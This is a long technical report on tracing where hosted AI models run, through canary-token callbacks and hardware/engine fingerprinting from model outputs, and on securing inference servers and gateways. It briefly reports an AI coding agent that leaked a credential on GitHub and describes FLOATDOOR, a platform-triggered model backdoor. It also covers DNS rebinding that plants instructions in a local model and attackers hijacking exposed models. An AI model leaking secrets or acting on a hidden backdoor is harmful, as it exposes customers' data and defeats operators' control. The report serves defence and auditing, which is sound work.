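Atlas Cloud, Novita, Phala and Together AI had also published incident notices by November 23, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格*. StreamLake warned its customers three days later. The table is based on the summaries by Cornelißen and in *Der Preis war nie das Modell*.

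| Company | What it confirmed | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Someone downloaded stored samples of customers' prompts | Requests to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, mainly on June 24 and July 4, 8 and 14 |
| Phala | An attacker took over an inference server and could read requests during processing | Requests to DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 through OpenRouter, October 21 to November 8 |
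| Novita | A routing error sent requests to MiniMax's official API, where third parties may have read or stored them | Some MiniMax requests, with no dates given |
| StreamLake | A scheduling error may have let third parties read or keep requests | Possibly requests to two MiniMax endpoints before October 22 |

Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to MiniMax M3, M2.7 or M3.1 Flash on its platform as exposed.

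Novita's notice gives the most information about where a model ran. MiniMax's service answered the misdirected requests from customers who had chosen Novita. But the notice doesn't identify the country, since a company's official API can run in several places.

Together AI's *Security event* (2026) concerns the theft of prompts sent to its serverless service, which lets customers use models without renting particular machines. According to Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026), the company had collected samples of these prompts for software testing and kept them in a private Hugging Face repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential for the repository on GitHub. The stolen data included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

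If the thief used one of those decoys, the callback would have come from the thief's machine. Its address would not have revealed where the model ran, because the thief's copy came from storage at Hugging Face and the model had run on Together AI's service. The decoy could still have helped an investigator who had bought the answer from a reseller. Finding the decoy among Together AI's samples would have shown that the reseller used Together AI.

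At Phala, the attacker could read prompts on the inference server itself. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that the attacker also breached Phala's monitoring dashboard. The server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so it didn't have the full benefit of the protected hardware that Phala sells. Even in a case like this, tracing a stolen key would lead to wherever the attacker chose to use it.

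### What a callback can locate

A callback gives the address from which someone used the secret. Whether this helps locate the model depends on who used it. Suppose an investigator thinks a service is equally likely to run in Germany or the US, and someone opens a planted link from a German address. If the visitor is a thief who rents servers wherever they are cheap, a German address is equally likely wherever the model runs, so the probability that it runs in Germany stays at 50%. If the visitor is the provider's own security system, the address is some evidence for Germany, because that system may run in the same data centre as the model, though it may instead run in a central office that checks traffic from every region.

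The recorded address may belong to a proxy or virtual private network (VPN) that passes on the visitor's traffic, rather than to the visitor. The first visit can also lead to others, because some browsers and company networks send links to a security service for checking, and that service may open them from another country. The earliest callback is therefore usually the best guide to who held the prompt, since later ones may come from companies that never saw it.

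The type of secret a visitor used also indicates how much of the prompt they saw. A system that collects only links can open a planted link but will miss a password a few lines below it, so someone who tries the password must have seen more of the prompt. The French seller used passwords and AWS keys, so the seller's logs evidently contained more than links. Automatic visits to links alone would fit the kind of monitoring that MiniMax described.

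An investigator can further narrow down the source of a leak by putting a different secret in each part of a request, such as one link in the instructions, another in the contract to be summarised and a third in an attached file. If only the link in the attached file produces callbacks, the leak may be in the system that stores or converts files, which could be in a different location from the model.

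### When nobody uses the secret

A lack of callbacks is weak evidence that nobody read or kept the prompts. A company can store every prompt for years without opening a link, and a thief who suspects that a credential is a decoy can avoid using it.

Small tests also miss readers who act only occasionally. Suppose someone at a provider uses one planted secret in 1,000. If the investigator sends *n* prompts and each has the same independent chance of producing a callback, the chance of hearing nothing is:

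P(silence) = 0.999^*n*

With 100 prompts, the chance of getting no callback is about 90%. The investigator would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of at least one. They would have to repeat this for every provider, and perhaps for every model and privacy setting, which helps explain why Dragos sent so many prompts. Detection is even harder when requests are stolen in bursts. In the largest breach, the stolen requests fell within a few short windows, so an investigator who sent 3,000 prompts outside those windows might have received no callbacks.

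The length of the test also matters. A test that ended after one day would have missed the visits that came 40 to 130 hours after the requests, and one that ended after three weeks would have missed the Feishu chat. Publicity may have made such tests less sensitive, since anyone who reads other people's prompts now has reason to expect decoys.

### Connections made by tools

Some callbacks come from the service's ordinary features. Many AI services let a model search the web, open pages or run code in a sandbox that limits what the code can reach. A customer who asks such a model to open a planted link should get a callback almost immediately. The callback's address belongs to the search tool or its proxy, which another company may operate, because the model only writes the request and receives the result.

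One large US provider was still visiting a planted link more than two months after Dragos sent a single request to its search endpoint. The link may have been added to a list of pages that the provider's crawler checks regularly. Such visits show that the search system kept the link, but not that anyone read the rest of the prompt.

Code in a sandbox can report the IP address it uses to reach the internet, and sometimes the machine's name or cloud region. These details describe the sandbox and may not describe the machines running the model. Providers have good reason to keep the two separate, because the sandboxed code may be hostile. A single answer could therefore involve a GPU in one company's data centre, a sandbox in another's and a search service in a third.

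Image links can help locate the machine that runs the model. Some services accept a link to an image, which the provider's systems must download before the model can process it. The inference engine vLLM can download the image itself, and its download requests include the name vLLM and a version number by default. If such a request arrives within a second of the customer sending a fresh link, it probably comes from the machine running the engine or from the gateway that connects that machine to the internet. But many services download images on a separate server first, and a reseller could do the same before passing on the customer's request.

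## Identifying the software and chips from a model's answers

The host's chips and software compute every word of a model's answer, so the wording is more closely tied to the host than a planted link, which reveals who used it, often from a machine that never ran the model. Different chips and programs round numbers differently, which occasionally changes a word. With enough prompts, an investigator can use these changes to identify the inference engine and the type of GPU, but only from a list of candidates prepared in advance.

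### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store only a limited number of digits, so they round the result of nearly every calculation. Language models commonly use BF16, a coarse 16-bit format. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078, and the computer rounds anything in between to one or the other.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. The result depends on which two numbers the computer adds first:

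- 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- 0.0016 + 1 = 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

Both orders give the same result in FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, but the order still changes the result of other sums, including 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2.

A model performs billions of these additions, mostly while multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). To save time, a GPU splits each long sum into parts, adds up the parts at the same time and combines the subtotals. The fastest way to split a sum varies from chip to chip. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same automatic search for the fastest settings on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. The search chose the same settings on all three GPUs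 for only three of nine matrix shapes.

The chips also differ in how they round numbers. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices quickly. The rounding inside these circuits is undocumented and varies between GPU generations.

Wimbauer and colleagues show the combined effect with two 100-by-100 matrices, one filled with 0.02 and the other with 0.005. Multiplying the matching entries gives 10,000 products of 0.0001 each, so the exact total is 1. An A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

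### How a rounding difference changes a word

For each token of an answer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the engine converts these scores into probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the engine always picks the most probable token instead of choosing randomly. A rounding difference does not affect the text when one token is far more probable than the rest, but it can change which token the engine picks when the top two are nearly tied.

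Yuan and colleagues found such a case when they gave one model the same question on differently configured machines. At one point in the answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers then diverged, because each word depends on the ones before it.

Wimbauer and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup (it did not). The probability of "Yes" was 38% with the SGLang engine on an A100 GPU and 56% with TensorRT-LLM on an H100, so the second system gave the wrong answer. The two systems also used different attention backends, so the example does not show how much of the change came from the GPU.

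Cooper and colleagues measured how often near ties occur by taking the gap between the natural logarithms of the two highest probabilities. Roughly 1% of tokens had a gap of 0.1 or less, which means the first candidate was at most about 10% more probable than the second. Running the model on a different GPU changed the gap by a median of 0.063.

These figures give a rough idea of how quickly answers diverge. For small gaps, the share of tokens with a gap below *x* was about 0.1*x*, so about 0.6% of tokens had a gap below 0.063. The change favours the second candidate only half the time, so about 0.3% of tokens would flip. The chance of at least one flip in an answer of 500 tokens is then:

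1 − 0.997^500 ≈ 78%

In the tests, the text differed between at least two of the three GPUs for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and problem set.

Answers can also change when the chip stays the same, because the number of requests in a batch affects how the GPU splits its sums. Cooper and colleagues compared repeated answers from a single GPU and found that up to 25% differed for this reason.

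They also found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 can mislead investigators because it inserts the current date. When tests ran over two days, this alone made up to 38% of prompts appear to give different results on different GPUs. Someone who collected reference answers on Monday and tested a service on Tuesday could wrongly conclude that the service used a different chip.

### Identification from output scores

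In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang and colleagues propose two ways to identify a platform. The first uses border inputs, which lie so close to the boundary between two answers that a model gives different answers on different platforms. For example, a program that labels photographs might label the same image "cat" when run on one GPU and "dog" when run on another.

To make one, they start with an ordinary image and change its pixels in small steps that increase this quantity, the loss:

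L(X) = CE(F_H(X), y′) + CE(F_H′(X), y)

Here X is the image, F_H(X) and F_H′(X) are the model's outputs for it on platforms H and H′, and y and y′ are the labels chosen on H and H′. CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that an output gives to a label, so it is large when the label is improbable. Both platforms usually start with the same label, and the first steps make that label less probable on both. Near the boundary with another label, a rounding difference can change the label on one platform before the other. An investigator can then send the finished image to a service and needs only the returned label to tell H from H′.

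Border inputs distinguished a Quadro RTX 8000 from an A100 in five of seven number formats. They did not distinguish the RTX 8000 from the GeForce RTX 2080 Ti in any of the seven, because those two chips have closely related designs and gave the same results. No input can separate chips that calculate identically. Changing the version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, also made no measurable difference.

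The technique doesn't work well for language models. The search is unstable because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly, only replaced with other words. It also needs a lot of GPU memory.

The second method suits language models better. It prompts a model for random words, which keeps the scores of many candidates close together, and records those scores. It then splits each score into its stored sign, exponent and fraction, and trains a standard classifier on the patterns.

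In the simplest test, the program distinguished an A100 from an A6000 every time. A harder test combined three GPUs, two number formats and three attention programs. The program chose the right one of the 18 combinations 83.9% of the time, against 5.6% by chance. Accuracy was 100% for every combination with BF16 but averaged 68% for those with FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 has finer steps, so its rounding differences are smaller.

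The method also worked on rented servers running SGLang, with 99.1% accuracy across 16 combinations. In a test with chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Amazon, its accuracy averaged 96.4%. Collecting training data took about 60,000 tokens per combination, which would cost at most $3 at the prices Zhang and colleagues quote.

All these results depend on the investigator being able to run the same model on each candidate platform. Zhang and colleagues tested the classification program on models absent from its training data and describe the results as up to three times better than chance. For language models, however, accuracy ranged from 23% to 60%, where chance was 25%. Those tests also distinguished only number formats, not GPUs, so they provide little evidence that the method can identify the chip behind an unknown model.

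Many services don't return scores. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) got them from only 164 of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter (23%). Those endpoints returned 5 to 20 scores per token, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the top 256 in several tests.

Scores from real services also fluctuate from one request to the next. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected lasting changes. Their method could not show whether a new model or new hardware was the cause, and the two providers that replied to their questions gave no details. Either could make an investigator's stored fingerprint outdated.

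### Identification from text alone

Wimbauer and colleagues need only the text of the answers. They use four types of prompt, each meant to bring out rounding differences at a different stage of the computation.

| Prompt | Number | Stage it tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a rare string of characters in ordinary text | 1,700 | Writing token by token | 1 if the answer contains the string, otherwise 0 |
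| Answer a question with yes or no | 5,000 | Reading the prompt | 1 if the answer starts with "yes", otherwise 0 |
| Find a number in a long text | 150 | Reading a long prompt in several parts | 1 if the answer contains the number, otherwise 0 |
| Repeat a sentence or word 100 times | 100 | Reusing stored intermediate results | Number of repetitions divided by 100 |

Each system therefore gets a list of 6,950 scores. The researchers used these lists to train random forests, programs that combine the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree makes its prediction through a series of simple checks, such as whether the answer to a particular question was "yes". One forest identifies the engine, another the attention backend and a third the GPU.

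The training data came from 30 systems. The researchers paired four engines (vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and LMDeploy) with the attention backends that each supports, out of six, and ran the resulting ten pairs on three GPUs (an H100, an A100 and an L4). They tested three models with about 3 to 7 billion parameters.

At temperature zero, the forests identified every component correctly for all three models. As few as 113 prompts were enough. About ten prompts identified the engine reliably, while the backend and the GPU took close to 100.

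The test conditions made the perfect score easier to achieve. The same 30 systems supplied the training and test data, and each system repeated its answers at temperature zero, so the forests only had to match a list of answers to one they had already seen. The researchers also kept every prompt at the same position in its batch, which a customer of a busy service can't do.

Above temperature zero, the engine chooses tokens partly at random, which hides many rounding differences. To compensate, the researchers collected 768 answers to each prompt for training and 50 for each test, then took a majority vote. The table gives the average accuracy for the three models. The last column covers tests where the training and test temperatures differed.

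| Component | Chance | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Different temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% | 38–49% |
| Attention backend | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% | 30–38% |
| GPU | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% | 34–42% |

Results varied widely between models. At temperature 0.9, the forests identified the GPU correctly 70% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B but only 47% for Llama 3.2. Accuracy stopped improving after 10 to 20 answers per prompt, but even ten answers to each of 113 prompts would take 1,130 requests.

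GPU identification was barely better than chance when the training and test temperatures differed. Investigators can often avoid this problem because many services let customers set the temperature. Otherwise, they can assume the service uses the default, or estimate the temperature from how much repeated answers vary.

Three other tests changed the conditions at temperature zero. In one, the researchers gave the models system prompts for a writing tutor, a travel guide and a personal trainer. Accuracy stayed at about 99.7%, but this test assumes that the attacker has already extracted the service's system prompt.

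In another experiment, they trained the forests on batches of 32, 64 and 128 requests and tested them on batches of 256. The forests still identified the engine 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. GPU accuracy was 97% for Qwen2.5-7B but only 68% for Qwen3-4B.

The last test left one component out of the training data, for example by removing every system with an A100, and then evaluated only systems that had it. Engine identification was the most robust to this change. But a forest can only output labels from its training data, so if a provider used a chip that the investigator had not included, the forest would still output H100, A100 or L4.

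### What an investigator needs to know first

The methods in both studies work best when the investigator already knows which model is running, which can be hard to establish. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) tested GLM-5.3 and its smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, with the eight questions used by LLMmap, a tool for identifying models, asking each model each question three times. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and question, the three answers were not all the same. Neither the answers' style nor what the models said about themselves distinguished the two versions. LLMmap's classifier covers 52 models, all from before July 2024.

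Knowing the model's name may not be enough to identify the chip. If a provider has compressed the model or trained it further, the model's answers could differ from the reference answers for reasons unrelated to the chip.

Another obstacle is building the reference systems, which Wimbauer and colleagues consider infeasible for the private systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outsiders can rent most chips but not a company's private engine. Even with open software, the number of combinations grows quickly. The 30 systems included only one version of each engine, and covering five versions of each would take 150 systems.

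*Hawkeye* (2026) aims to reproduce the results of tensor cores exactly on ordinary processors, which would let an investigator generate reference answers without renting every GPU. The investigator would still need to know the order in which the provider's software adds numbers. Cooper and colleagues say that imitating hardware this way is about ten times slower.

Near ties, which text fingerprints rely on, are common on commercial services. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, sent single-token prompts to 131 endpoints from 34 providers, three times each at temperature zero. On 78% of the endpoints, at least one prompt produced different first words. But this also means that many real services don't repeat their answers at temperature zero, so the perfect accuracy from the laboratory is unlikely to carry over to them.

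The team used these prompts to detect changes, not to identify chips. It monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change coincided with Together AI's announcement that it was redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a newer model. A sudden change in a fingerprint may therefore come from a change of model rather than hardware.

No independent group appears to have repeated the identification tests of Wimbauer and colleagues. Cooper and colleagues found that answers differ between GPUs, including for Llama 3.2, which both teams tested. This supports the mechanism the tests rely on, but it does not show that an outsider can work out which GPU produced an answer.

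### From a chip to a place

Identifying the chip narrows down a model's location only if few hosts offer that chip, and many clouds rent out the H100, A100 and L4. Even Amazon's Inferentia, which Zhang and colleagues included in one test, would point to Amazon's cloud but not to a particular region.

An uncertain identification is weaker still. Suppose an investigator thinks a service has a 70% chance of using an H100, 20% an A100 and 10% an L4. A forest that is right 58% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the other two chips, then classifies the chip as an L4. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an L4 rises from 10% to only about 23%.

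Fingerprints may be more useful for checking a specific claim. A customer who pays for an H100 needs reference answers only from an H100 and from the cheaper GPUs the provider might have substituted. If the provider's answers match one of the cheaper GPUs much better, the customer has reason to question the provider. But a mismatch with the H100 would not prove that the provider had cheated, because a different engine version or batch size could also cause it.

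An investigator could also compare services with each other instead of with reference systems. If a reseller offers an open model, the investigator could send the same prompts to the reseller and to each provider of that model and look for the closest match, without knowing anyone's engine or chip. However, two providers with the same software and hardware could look identical, and Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found that near ties tend to recur when different providers serve the same model. If two services gave unstable answers to a few of the same prompts, that would therefore be weak evidence that they use the same host. The comparison would also fail if a router spread the prompts across several providers.

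### Hiding the fingerprint

Providers have reasons besides secrecy to reduce these differences. For example, *FLOATDOOR* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can tamper with a model so that it misbehaves only on a chosen platform.

One defence is to add random noise to the model's parameters or inputs. Wimbauer and colleagues point out that the noise must be strong enough to change some answers. They think this is probably acceptable for most everyday uses but may not be for medical decisions or safety-critical controls. Services that return scores can instead randomly change some of the bits in those scores. Zhang and colleagues expect this to take very little extra computing.

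Another defence is to make every platform calculate the same way. Using FP32 throughout comes close, but according to Yuan and colleagues it doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, uses 34% less memory than full FP32 by storing the model in 16 bits and converting each part to FP32 just before using it. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, at most 0.51% of problems still produced different text on different GPUs.

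ReproFuse, from Cooper and colleagues, fixes the order of the sums in the model's largest calculations. It runs 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. Across 12 combinations of model and test, only one problem still produced different text on different GPUs, so there would be almost no differences in text to use as a fingerprint.

The scores still differed slightly. ReproFuse does not cover the attention calculations, and the gap between the top two scores was exactly the same on the H100 as on the other GPUs at only about 10% of positions. A service that returned precise scores might still reveal that it used an H100. ReproFuse also avoids tensor cores, which are much of the reason to pay for an H100. In the team's tests, most of the model's layers ran faster on the L40S, a cheaper GPU.

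Wimbauer and colleagues consider a uniform system unrealistic for large services, because providers need different hardware for different budgets, speeds and model sizes. If only a few providers adopted such a system, its unusual arithmetic could identify their software.

Software that keeps a GPU's results the same whatever the batch size would probably make the chip easier to identify, because it removes random variation but not the differences between chips. Such software exists, but it makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower. Cooper and colleagues note that its results still differ between types of GPU.

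Rate limits are the easiest defence to introduce because they don't change the model's answers. A provider can limit the number and length of prompts each customer sends, which slows down an attacker who needs hundreds or thousands of answers for a fingerprint. But the attacker can spread the prompts across several accounts, and many of the prompts look like ordinary yes-or-no questions.

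## Preventing leaks and checking for them

Most leaks have simpler causes than rounding differences, and simpler remedies, such as closing a port, deleting a header or replacing a key. Each remedy stops only some observers. A login prevents strangers from listing a server's models, but it doesn't remove a folder path from a published model file or revoke a key that an employee pasted into a public notebook.

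Official advice is mostly general. According to SecurityWeek's summary, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends strict access controls, audits, penetration tests, logging, regular patching and plans for deleting components securely. To follow such advice, an operator has to know how each piece of software behaves by default.

### Keeping strangers out

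By default, Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same computer can reach. Ollama has no login by default, so this address is its only protection, and running Ollama in a Docker container can remove it. Docker warns that publishing a container's port opens it to the outside world as well as to the host machine. Putting 127.0.0.1 before the port number when publishing the port keeps it local.

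A firewall on the same machine may not help. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* explains that Docker creates its own firewall rules for published ports, and Cornelißen notes that this traffic bypasses ufw, a common Linux firewall tool. An operator can therefore block port 11434 in ufw and see the rule listed while the server is still open. In Docker versions before 28.0.0, machines on the same local network segment could reach even a port published on 127.0.0.1.

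A model server that accepts connections only from its own computer can still be reached through the owner's web browser on that computer. In an attack called DNS rebinding, a web page's domain name first leads to the attacker's server and then to an address on the visitor's machine. The browser treats both as the same site, so code on the page can send requests to a local program. According to *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (The Hacker News, 2026), this method could plant lasting instructions in a model on Windows computers that run Ollama for NVIDIA's NemoClaw software. Requiring a login would stop these requests, because the web page doesn't have the password.

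For remote access, operators usually put the engine behind a reverse proxy, a server that checks incoming requests and forwards the acceptable ones. Ollama's documentation has examples for the proxy nginx and for two tunnelling services. These examples only forward requests, and Cornelißen reminds readers to add a login themselves. An operator who copies the nginx example unchanged puts a server with no login on the internet under a domain name.

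The engine vLLM can require an access key, but only for paths that begin with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere, according to vLLM's *Security*. A path meant for Amazon's SageMaker service reaches the same model without a key. Other unprotected paths return the software version and the current load, and some can pause the engine or change the model's weights. A stranger who can't list the models on such a server could still learn its exact version and look up that version's known flaws.

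vLLM therefore recommends a proxy that forwards only an approved list of paths and blocks the rest. The proxy also separates management from inference. Customers can send prompts, while only administrators on a private network can load, replace or delete models.

Connections between an operator's own machines need the same protection. When vLLM spreads a model over several machines, the machines exchange data without encryption. PyTorch, which handles part of this exchange, can open a port to every network its machine is connected to, even when vLLM runs on a single machine. These ports have no login option, so operators have to block access to them with a firewall.

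LiteLLM, the forwarding software, accepts connections from other machines by default. Zenity Labs, a security research group, notes that LiteLLM accepts any key unless the owner sets a master key. Many owners also keep the placeholder key from the instructions, which attackers know to try.

Even a properly configured login can fail. In *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, the security company Wiz describes a flaw it found in the part of LiteLLM that connects models to outside tools. When a key failed the check, LiteLLM granted full access to that part instead of refusing. Attackers used the flaw on Wiz's decoy servers by sending a single letter as the key and requesting the list of models. The fix was a software update, because no choice of key would have helped.

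### What intruders do next

*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes three break-ins that Microsoft investigated. In the first, intruders probably used known flaws to get into a LiteLLM gateway that was open to the internet. They read its environment variables, which contained providers' access keys and the login for its database. They used that login to copy two tables. One listed the models behind the gateway and could include each provider's address and key. The other contained the keys the gateway had issued to its users.

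The first table is better evidence of where a company's models run than anything visible from outside, because it gives the provider and address for each model. An observer would otherwise have to infer these from headers and delays. The intruders apparently wanted the keys and the computing power, but the same theft would have exposed the deployment environment.

The second break-in affected RAGFlow, which lets a model answer questions using a company's documents. The intruders changed the program so that whenever someone entered a new provider key, it sent them a copy along with the provider type, model name and endpoint details. Microsoft found an early sign of the break-in: the server had opened a link the intruders controlled several days before they ran any code. A canary token works the same way, except that here the attacker was the one waiting for the callback.

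The third involved Kestra, a program that automates workflows. The intruders could reach Docker's control channel from inside Kestra's container, so they could read the environment variables of the other containers on the machine. They also installed cryptocurrency-mining software.

Wiz's decoys attracted attackers who knew the software well. On LiteLLM decoys, attackers took the master key from the running program's memory because it was not in any file. Where the placeholder key worked, they asked the model for its name, which would help them decide whether to steal the provider's key, use the model for free or move on. On another decoy, an attacker hid a mining program in a folder called .claude, a name an AI server's administrator would expect to see.

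Some attackers want to use the model itself. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs recorded three operators who tried to use its decoys as the model behind other tools. One sent a 140,000-character prompt with instructions for an automated hacking program and directed it at a French auction site. Another supplied 150 hacking tools but no target. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reported in October on an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

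The owner of a hijacked model pays for the computing and may also be blamed for attacks that use it, since an investigator could trace an attack to the owner's address.

### Limiting what a break-in exposes

Microsoft recommends blocking all outgoing connections except those to approved addresses. In the LiteLLM case, the intruders' program had three ways of sending stolen data, in case one failed. Because this rule filters by destination, it would have blocked all three. It would also stop a visitor from making an Ollama server download a model from an unapproved address.

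The rule also helps to hide the engine. A customer can learn the address of the machine that downloads an image, as with planted image links. vLLM lets the operator list the domains it may download media from, and it can refuse redirects, which could otherwise lead from an approved site to an unapproved one. Without such a list, a customer could give the engine a link to its cloud's metadata service, an internal address where a rented machine looks up details about itself. These usually include its region and sometimes temporary credentials.

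Filtering outgoing traffic has limits. In the Kestra case, the intruders saved some of the collected data in Kestra's own storage. Someone with access to Kestra could presumably have read it there through the normal interface, without a suspicious outgoing connection.

Sources disagree on where to keep keys. Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication* suggests environment variables or a secrets manager, a separate service that gives keys to approved programs. Microsoft advises against environment variables because the intruders it described read them. A secrets manager is safer, but a program still has to hold a key in memory while using it, and the attackers Wiz described searched memory too.

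Limiting what each key can do is more dependable. Microsoft recommends issuing separate keys to each team, with spending limits, and giving the gateway a database account that can reach only the tables it needs. LiteLLM can issue such keys for a vLLM server, so developers never connect to the server directly. If a key with a $50 monthly limit leaks, the thief can spend at most $50 a month and learn about only one team's models.

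Anyone who can reach an Ollama server that is signed in to Ollama's cloud can run cloud models on the owner's account, and the owner may have forgotten that the server is signed in. Owners who need only local models can turn off the cloud features with one setting.

### Removing metadata

A gateway is the natural place to clean up responses because every response passes through it. The safest method is to send only the headers on an approved list. Deleting known headers is riskier because the next version of the engine may add new ones.

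The gateway can also replace the provider's identifiers with random ones and keep an internal record of which original each one replaced. Outsiders then no longer see a prefix such as "msg_vrtx_", but support staff can still look up the original identifier if a customer reports a bad answer. Similarly, the gateway can send customers a general error message with a reference number and keep the details, such as the internal server name, in the operator's log. The operator should also give each model a public name, so that vLLM's model list doesn't contain a folder path.

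Software often adds headers that its user doesn't know about, even when that user is an attacker. The third operator in Zenity Labs' study used OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which sent a header containing a GitHub user name and a project. The researchers traced these to an anonymous account that probably belonged to the operator.

For model files, the publisher can again start from an approved list. The configuration file needs the model's structure and number format but not the folder it came from. Training settings, checkpoints and TensorBoard logs can usually stay private. Weights need a fresh header with only the necessary fields. The publisher should also check that the file ends where the last block of numbers ends, since GGUF files can carry extra data after that point, and should clear the output from notebooks before releasing them.

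A container image needs rebuilding if any of its layers ever contained a secret. The usual method is to compile the program in one image and copy only the finished files into a new one. If the old image was public, the operator also has to replace the secret, since anyone may have kept a copy.

### Clearing memory and logs

An operator can reduce the overhead of erasing memory by doing it only when a GPU passes from one customer to another, or avoid it by giving customers with sensitive data their own machines. By default, Ollama keeps a model in memory for five minutes after use. Operators can set it to unload the model immediately, but this does not guarantee that the memory is erased.

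Updates matter more than any of these settings when the software has a memory flaw. After Cyera announced the Ollama flaw, CERT.UG, Uganda's national computer emergency team, told organisations to upgrade, put their servers behind a firewall or a proxy with a login, and replace any keys that might have been in memory. Replacing the keys is necessary because stolen keys can still work after an upgrade.

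Logs need an expiry date, which can differ by field. An operator might delete the text of prompts after a few days but keep timestamps, request identifiers and the names of the serving machines for several months, because those fields are enough to investigate most faults. Even after deletion, copies of the text may remain in backups, in a monitoring service and, as at Together AI, in test data.

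### What breaks when operators remove too much

An operator who deletes every identifier makes faults harder to find. The corrupted Claude answers of 2025 came only from TPU servers. If Anthropic had kept no record of which chip produced each answer, its engineers would have seen occasional bad output with no pattern. Operators need to keep these records internally, even if they don't share them with customers.

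Researchers can use a code such as OpenAI's system_fingerprint to notice that the system changed halfway through an experiment. They lose this warning if a gateway removes the code. A replacement code that changes whenever the backend does would preserve the warning without copying the provider's own code.

Provenance, the record of where a model and its parts came from, is harder to reconcile with secrecy. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that newer official guidance tells organisations to require an AI bill of materials from suppliers, and a similar list for ordinary software. These lists cover much of what an operator might want to hide. An operator can sensibly publish the name of the base model and a checksum for each file, and give customers the list of software and subcontractors under contract, while leaving details such as the name of an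 engineer's home folder out of both.

Deleting logs quickly can make a breach worse. Cornelißen notes that the EU's data protection law generally gives a company 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to report it. A company with no logs can't tell which customers were affected, so it may have to warn them all.

### Checking one's own servers

An operator can scan its own addresses as an outsider would. Cornelißen recommends running the test from a different network, for example through a phone's mobile connection with any VPN switched off. The test asks the server for its list of models. If the server returns a list, even an empty one, it is open. If the request times out, the server may still be reachable over IPv6, on another port, or through a domain name, proxy or tunnel. Rented machines set up "just for testing" are easy to miss.

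Some commercial scanners do this automatically. Nessus, a widely used scanner, has included a check for Ollama servers without a login since March 2026. Its maker, Tenable, rates this problem 10 out of 10 for severity. The insecurestack blogger showed why by deleting a model from a private test server without a password. Ollama documents the delete command as a normal feature, so it is debatable whether this is a flaw or a design choice, but the practical advice is the same.

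A company can also watch the public certificate logs for new certificates under its own domains and find out who requested any it doesn't recognise. It should search its public code, notebooks, container images and datasets for working keys, as Truffle Security did across Hugging Face. If it finds one of its keys in someone else's dataset, it should replace the key before asking for the old one to be removed, because copies spread.

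Canary tokens can reveal intruders whom these checks miss. In Microsoft's cases, intruders looked in the gateway's environment variables and its database, so a decoy AWS key could go among the variables and a decoy user key in the database. No legitimate program uses either key, so a single use is strong evidence of a break-in. The Dragos tests showed, though, that the absence of an alert is much weaker evidence that no break-in has occurred.

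### Choosing what to alert on

Listing queries are an obvious thing to watch, but whether alerts on them are useful depends on who can reach the server. Lenhard's totals for Vectoral's 14 decoys work out at about 1,090 requests per decoy per day:

426,832 / (14 × 28) ≈ 1,089

Listing queries and similar checks made up 76.5% of these, so alerting on each one would produce about 830 alerts a day on every server, and staff would soon ignore them. But on a private engine that should receive requests only from its gateway, even one such query from another machine deserves an alert.

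Zenity Labs suggests looking for requests for models that the server doesn't have, unusually long prompts, and large sets of tools. These signs appear in each request because it contains the full conversation and instructions. But an operator who promises zero data retention (ZDR) has to check for them while processing the request, without saving the text. MiniMax's security monitoring itself leaked information.

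Wiz and Microsoft both recommend monitoring which programs start other programs. A gateway's job is to forward text, so it has little reason to open a command shell. If it does, something is probably wrong, regardless of which flaw an intruder may have used. Microsoft warns that a single sign may come from ordinary maintenance and treats a combination of signs as stronger evidence. An example is a gateway that starts a shell, reads its own environment variables and then connects to an unknown address.

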